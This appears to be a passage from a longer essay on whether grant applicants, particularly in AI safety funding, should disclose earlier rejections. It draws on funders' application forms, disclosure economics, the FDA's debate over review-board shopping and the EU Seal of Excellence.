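A funder can learn about earlier rejections by asking the applicant, which takes less work than writing to every other funder. Applicants should answer honestly. But a general duty to disclose would work badly at present, because funders have trouble checking the answers and seldom give applicants reasons for a rejection that they could pass on.

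### What application forms ask

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) once required applicants to say which funders had declined to support the same or similar work, and to guess why. This was one of four questions about other funders in its *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, a form SFF has since replaced. Applicants also had to list their large recent grants and the money they were seeking elsewhere, with some idea of their chances of getting it. An optional question covered earlier funders who had stopped or reduced their support.

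The optional question may have been the most useful of the four. A funder that has never dealt with the applicants can easily misread a proposal, while a former backer has usually seen what they did with its money. (Some backers leave for unrelated reasons, as Good Ventures did when it stopped funding whole areas.)

Government research funders tend to ask only about money that applicants have or might soon get. In its *Call for proposals* (2025), ARIA, a British research agency with a programme on AI safety, asked applicants whether they had secured funding for a similar project or were seeking it for the same one. It repeated the question in the programme's next phase. In the United States, the NIH has required a common form for "current and pending support" since 25 January 2026. Researchers use it to list their active projects and any proposals that a funder is still considering, but not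 proposals that have been rejected.

Applicants have little reason to hide a pending application, and knowing about it helps funders share costs. One commenter on a funding thread knew of a grantee that both Open Philanthropy and the EA Infrastructure Fund (a sister fund of the LTFF) had approved. The funders then agreed what each would give.

Funders can also learn of rejections by asking about pending applications more than once. The NIH collects its form with the application, again when an award is likely, and in progress reports. If BlueDot did the same, the pair with the bug-spotting study might list a pending TAIF application in March, then neither a TAIF application nor a TAIF grant in June. BlueDot could then guess that TAIF had rejected the application.

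Several AI safety funders don't mention past rejections in their published instructions. Lightcone Commons requires four sections covering what the applicants are working on, what they would do with funding, who is involved, and logistical details. Applicants to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research with about $40 million to spend, first sent a 300-word expression of interest. Those who advanced then sent research plans, a budget, a timeline and a description of their organisation. The LTFF's form had a section called "Alternatives to funding", where, according to Grantable's *EA Funds*, applicants were supposed to say if they were applying to more than one of EA Funds' funds.

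Funders also ask about other applications in conversation. One applicant wrote in 2023 that funders definitely wanted to know where else they had applied and what had happened. The applicant would describe the feedback and say which parts they agreed with.

### A question asked in the open

PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, got the same question in public when it appealed for donations online. A reader asked what SFF and other funders had told it, as far as it knew and could share. The reader said another funder's refusal might be a reason not to give, but donors who relied too much on a few grantmakers could miss great opportunities.

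PauseAI US replied that it would receive feedback because it had passed SFF's Speculation Grant stage, and that it would share what it could. Other commenters suggested a reason to discount any refusal, saying that some major funders had personal investments in companies building advanced AI and that Jaan Tallinn, who funds SFF, had invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. One added that Tallinn leaves grant decisions to others because of this conflict, but that those people might favour the industry more than they realise. Nobody showed that investments had influenced a decision about PauseAI US.

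Unlike a private answer on a form, a public answer reaches every possible donor at once, and anyone at the funders concerned can correct it if it is false. However, a public thread attracts guesses about funders' motives, and a small project may not want strangers to read a list of its rejections.

### Why silence can count as an answer

Economists have argued that a duty to disclose may be unnecessary. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), considered sellers who can prove how good their product is. In what economists call unravelling, buyers assume that a seller who offers no proof has something to hide, so every seller except the worst does better by offering it.

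When projects apply to the running example's five funders one at a time in random order, about 11 percent of all applications come from strong projects, but the share among first-time applications is 20 percent. First-time applicants therefore gain by showing that nobody has rejected them. Once they do, only 7 percent of the remaining applications come from strong projects. Applicants with one rejection have a 12 percent chance of being strong, so they now do better by admitting it than by staying silent. The same reasoning then applies to applicants with two rejections, and so on.

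| Who discloses their record | Chance that a silent applicant's project is strong |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 11% |
| Applicants with no rejections | 7% |
| Applicants with at most one | 5% |
| Applicants with at most two | 3% |
| Applicants with at most three | 2% |

In the end only applicants with four rejections stay silent, so a funder that hears nothing knows exactly how many they have had.

The old application form of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) put mild pressure of this kind on applicants. It let them choose whether to grant several permissions, such as letting reviewers publish their evaluations. SFF warned that some reviewers might look more favourably on applicants who granted broader permissions, because outsiders could then check more facts, though other reviewers might sympathise with those who refused.

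### Why it fails for grants

Unravelling happens only if funders notice when applicants don't mention earlier rejections. Applicants can fully answer Lightcone Commons' four sections without mentioning any. A funder can't conclude much from the omission, because most people wouldn't think to volunteer their rejections.

A bigger problem is that applicants can prove a rejection by forwarding an email, but can't prove that they were never rejected. Someone with four rejections can write "none", so first-time applicants can't set themselves apart by giving the same answer.

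Honest first-time applicants lose most when others hide earlier rejections. Suppose half of the applicants with earlier rejections claim to have none. Only about 13 percent of those who claim this would then have strong projects, barely above the 11 percent for all applicants. A funder that allows for the lying will give a real first-time applicant a 13 percent chance of having a strong project, when the true chance is 20 percent.

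Checks could help even if funders didn't check every applicant. In the example, each funder receives about 73 applications and likes about ten, so it could send those ten names to the other four funders shortly before paying. Even occasional checks would deter lying if it had consequences. The pair's grant is worth $20,000 more to them than their next-best option, so if hiding their rejections raised their chance of getting it by ten percentage points, they would gain $2,000 on average. If getting caught would cost them $20,000 in future grants, even a selfish pair should tell the truth once the chance of detection is above 10 percent.

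The unravelling also stops when applicants aren't told why they were rejected. Imagine 100 applicants with one rejection each, half of them turned down for something unrelated to quality, such as a legal limit. If every funder gave written reasons, those 50 would show theirs, and a later funder would know that the silent 50 had failed on the merits. But if only one applicant in ten received reasons, just five of those 50 would have a helpful one to show. The other 45 would make up 47 percent of the 95 silent applicants, so a later funder would learn almost nothing from silence.

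### Ethics boards considered the same rule

In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board has to approve medical research on people before it starts. In 1998 the inspector general of the US health department reported hearing of a few cases in which researchers or companies disliked one board's review and switched to another board without telling it about the first review. The inspector general recommended requiring them to tell each board about any earlier reviews. The aim was to make sure the second board knew the first one's concerns, not to prevent second opinions.

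The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comment on the idea. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2002) shows how hard the duty would be to define. A board can approve a study with conditions, ask for changes or order a further review, and each of these might count as unfavourable. It is also unclear whether the duty would cover a researcher who knows that a board rejected a colleague's identical study, or one who hears of a rejection after a second board has said yes. A rule that covers only unfavourable reviews presumes that rejections are more likely to be right than approvals. The FDA also expected the rule to be hard to enforce, because it wouldn't know about the earlier reviews itself.

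Respondents disagreed about whether a problem existed. *Under scrutiny*, an article in the trade press, quotes several of them. Robert Nelson, who chaired the board at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, thought that board shopping might be widespread. *Under scrutiny* reports that other institutions were running a study his board had rejected, and that he had no assurance their boards had heard its concerns. GlaxoSmithKline saw no evidence that existing safeguards were inadequate. The American Society of Gene Therapy worried that if a board approved a study another had refused and a patient was harmed, the earlier refusal could be used against that board in court.

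The FDA dropped the idea in 2006. According to FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006), most of the 55 comments came from people who had little or no first-hand knowledge of board shopping and didn't think it was a significant problem. Many feared that exchanging information between boards would add work and delay without better protecting patients. The government office responsible for protecting research subjects also had no reason to think shopping happened regularly. The FDA concluded that board shopping either didn't happen or wasn't serious enough to justify a rule.

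Board members' lack of first-hand knowledge of shopping is weak evidence that it is rare, because a second board won't know about an earlier refusal if the researchers don't disclose it. Nelson knew only because his board was the one that had refused.

It is well known that people in AI safety reapply, and SFF encourages it, so disclosure can't be dismissed there on the grounds that reapplying is rare. Workload is also less of a concern, because the boards worried about maintaining a system for exchanging reviews, whereas applicants to a funder could write a few lines about their own history.

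In another response to the FDA, Stacey Berg, who chaired review boards at Baylor College of Medicine, raised a better objection. Berg argued that since every board must review every study completely, a board gains nothing from hearing that another board approved it. A funder that read every proposal thoroughly could make a similar argument about earlier rejections. But an SFF recommender may have 20 seconds for a first look, and even a thorough reading won't show that an applicant took an earlier grant and produced nothing.

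### Whether, by whom and why

A duty could require applicants to disclose only that a funder rejected them, or also which funder it was and what reasons it gave.

The bare fact is easy to report and easy to misread, because the funder may have liked the project and run out of money.

The funder's name helps a little with this. A later funder can check whether the project was outside the earlier funder's remit, consider how selective that funder is, and write to someone there. But a famous name may have too much influence. The FDA feared that a board would copy a well-known institution's decision even when that decision had no good basis, and might reject a sound study "defensively". Funders have a similar incentive, because if BlueDot backs a project that Coefficient Giving refused and the project goes badly, people will ask why BlueDot ignored the warning.

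The reasons for a rejection matter most, but applicants are the least reliable source for them. On its old form, SFF asked applicants only to guess the reasons. Applicants who received written reasons should paste in the funder's words, and those who received none should be able to say so without penalty.

Funders would also have to decide what counts as a rejection. A sensible rule would cover only decisions on a full proposal for substantially the same project, made within the last year or two. Expressions of interest shouldn't count. Open Philanthropy encouraged people to have a low bar for sending one, and to send several if they had several projects. If applicants had to declare every unsuccessful one for years, fewer people would try out early ideas. A month without donations on Manifund shouldn't count either, nor should failing to be picked by any of 40 Speculators, since most of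 them may never have opened the application.

### Rejections that work as recommendations

Some rejections reflect well on a proposal, and the European Union gives applicants a certificate for them. The European Commission's *Seal of Excellence* describes the certificate as a quality label for proposals that met the standard of an EU programme but went unfunded because the budget was too small. Holders can show it to national, regional or other funders.

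The scheme still runs on a large scale. According to the European Commission's *MSCA Seal of Excellence awarded to 9,847 outstanding postdoctoral researchers* (2026), the EU's main postdoctoral fellowship programme evaluated 16,836 proposals in its latest call and selected 1,610. Another 9,847, about 65 percent of those it rejected, scored at least 85 percent and received the seal. The seal therefore mostly separates fairly good proposals from poor ones. Not having one is stronger evidence, since it means the rejected proposal scored below 85 percent.

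Start-ups can also earn a seal, but the test is stricter because expert juries must find that the project deserved funding. The European Commission's *Receiving the Seal of Excellence* adds that the agency in charge can share a company's contact details with other funders if the company has agreed.

A certificate is useful only if other funders act on it. Science|Business' *EU's Seal of Excellence scheme isn't working, auditors say* reports that, during the EU research programme that ended in 2020, the EU's auditors found that the seal had not made it easier to apply for money and that not all funders recognised it. According to Science|Business' *Data corner*, 10,811 fellowship applicants held seals at one point, for projects worth €2 billion. Some countries had set up programmes for them, but the three with the most holders (the United Kingdom, Spain and France) had no national scheme.

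In March 2016, the contractor Leidos launched the Online Partnership to Accelerate Research (OnPAR) with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Researchers could enter applications that had scored well but just missed funding. The University of Notre Dame's *Give Your Application a Second Chance With OnPAR* explains that Leidos showed the abstracts to interested foundations and companies, which could then ask to see more and negotiate a grant. Funders could also see the NIH reviewers' scores, according to Boston University. A year later, Leidos (2017) announced a partner whose software would route applications to suitable funders. It is unclear whether OnPAR is still running.

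AI safety funders could copy the seal by adding the sentence "We would have funded this if we had more money" to a rejection email. After its 2026 round, grantmaking.ai could have sent that sentence to the at least 58 endorsed projects that got no money.

The sentence would also count against rejected applicants who didn't get it. Suppose the funder in the running example likes 18 projects and can afford nine. Without the sentence, a later funder would give each of the 91 rejected projects a 16 percent chance of being strong. With it, the nine near misses rise to 56 percent and the other 82 fall to 12 percent. The sentence gives later funders useful information as long as the first funder is strict about who gets it. If the first funder sent it to two-thirds of rejected applicants out of kindness, later funders would soon ignore it.

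### Four possible rules

The simplest rule is not to require disclosure. This protects applicants from readers who mark a plan down merely because someone else refused it, as happened in the experiment where students saw a line about an earlier rejection. But it also keeps later funders from learning about earlier rejections, so more weak projects get money. Nor does it guarantee applicants a fresh start, because funders who know one another will still talk, and applicants then have no chance to give their side.

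A duty that nobody enforces would be little better. Suppose half of the applicants in the running example disclosed their rejections, half hid them, and ten funders believed everyone. The funders would gain about $50,000, compared with $600,000 if everyone disclosed. Hiding rejections would raise a strong project's chance of getting money from 75 percent to almost 100 percent, and a weak project's from 19 percent to 65 percent. A rule that rewards lying this much shouldn't go on a form until funders are ready to check the answers.

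Funders could instead ask only the applicants they are seriously considering, and expect a truthful answer. The question then takes a few minutes of a conversation that would happen anyway, and the funder can check ten answers more easily than 73. Funders might question strangers but not people they already know, so a funder that asks anyone on its shortlist should ask everyone on it.

Applicants should also be able to reply to what earlier funders said. Open Philanthropy did something like this within its own call. It told some people to revise and resubmit their expressions of interest, and kept the form open for three more months so they could. The pair could tell BlueDot that TAIF had doubted whether six months was long enough, that they agreed, and that they had since dropped two of their five experiments. BlueDot would learn more from this than from the rejection alone, and could judge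 how well the pair respond to criticism. Applicants who write well would benefit more than they deserve, which is another reason to include the earlier funder's own words.

As with other funders' opinions, reviewers should see earlier rejections and the applicant's reply to them only after giving the project a first score. Lightcone Commons could do this fairly easily, because its applications are documents that people can edit after submitting them. It could hide a section on earlier decisions from each evaluator until that evaluator had ranked the project. A small fund could send reviewers the rejections and reply in a second email.

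The best approach is for funders to score applications first, then ask everyone on the shortlist about earlier rejections, with room to respond to them, and check the answers of applicants they are about to fund. This wouldn't be enough for a project that might do serious harm. Applicants who know that a funder rejected them for that reason have the most to gain by hiding it, and many won't know because the funder never told them. For these projects, the later funder has to ask the other funders itself.

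### Reasons before questions

Some people in the field think funders should give applicants usable feedback before demanding an account of earlier rejections, partly for reasons of fairness. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) old form required applicants to guess why other funders had declined, but SFF gives no feedback to applicants it doesn't recommend for funding. If one of them later had to explain SFF's refusal to another funder, they could only guess. PauseAI US expected feedback because it had passed the Speculation Grant stage, but under the rules SFF published in March 2026, passing that stage alone would no longer entitle it to feedback.

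The practical case against disclosure is stronger. If funders don't give reasons for rejections, applicants can disclose only the verdicts, and bare verdicts start cascades. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports explaining what TAIF supported and why, but these won't give rejected applicants the reasons they need.

Funders say they don't have time to give reasons, as the LTFF grantmaker did, but even a brief reason can be useful. A reviewer could tick one of five boxes: outside our scope, good but beyond our budget, below our bar, too unclear to judge, or possible harm. At 15 seconds per project, grantmaking.ai would have needed a little over two hours to do this for all 548 projects that received nothing.

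One applicant has suggested a version of this to a funder. The funder would score every application on several dimensions and publish totals, such as the share it would have funded with more money or the share with a flaw in the plan for achieving results. Applicants could also request some of their own scores by automatic email. The person who suggested this expected some gaming but argued that if the criteria track real value, people who tailor their applications to them will also end up with better projects. That is partly right, since someone who learns that their plan was unclear will write a clearer one. But an applicant who learns which topics a funder likes may only change the topic.

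Tick-boxes can mislead too. A tactful reviewer may tick "beyond our budget" for a project they thought poor, and the next funder would then mistake the rejection for a recommendation. Few reviewers will want to tick "possible harm" if the applicant can see and dispute it. Funders could add "no reason given" as a sixth option, and other funders who see it could ask why the project was rejected.

No funder can make another explain its rejections, so BlueDot should be able to ask the pair what happened at TAIF even if TAIF hasn't given reasons. BlueDot can fairly be expected to give reasons for its own rejections, and to accept "they didn't tell us" as a complete answer.
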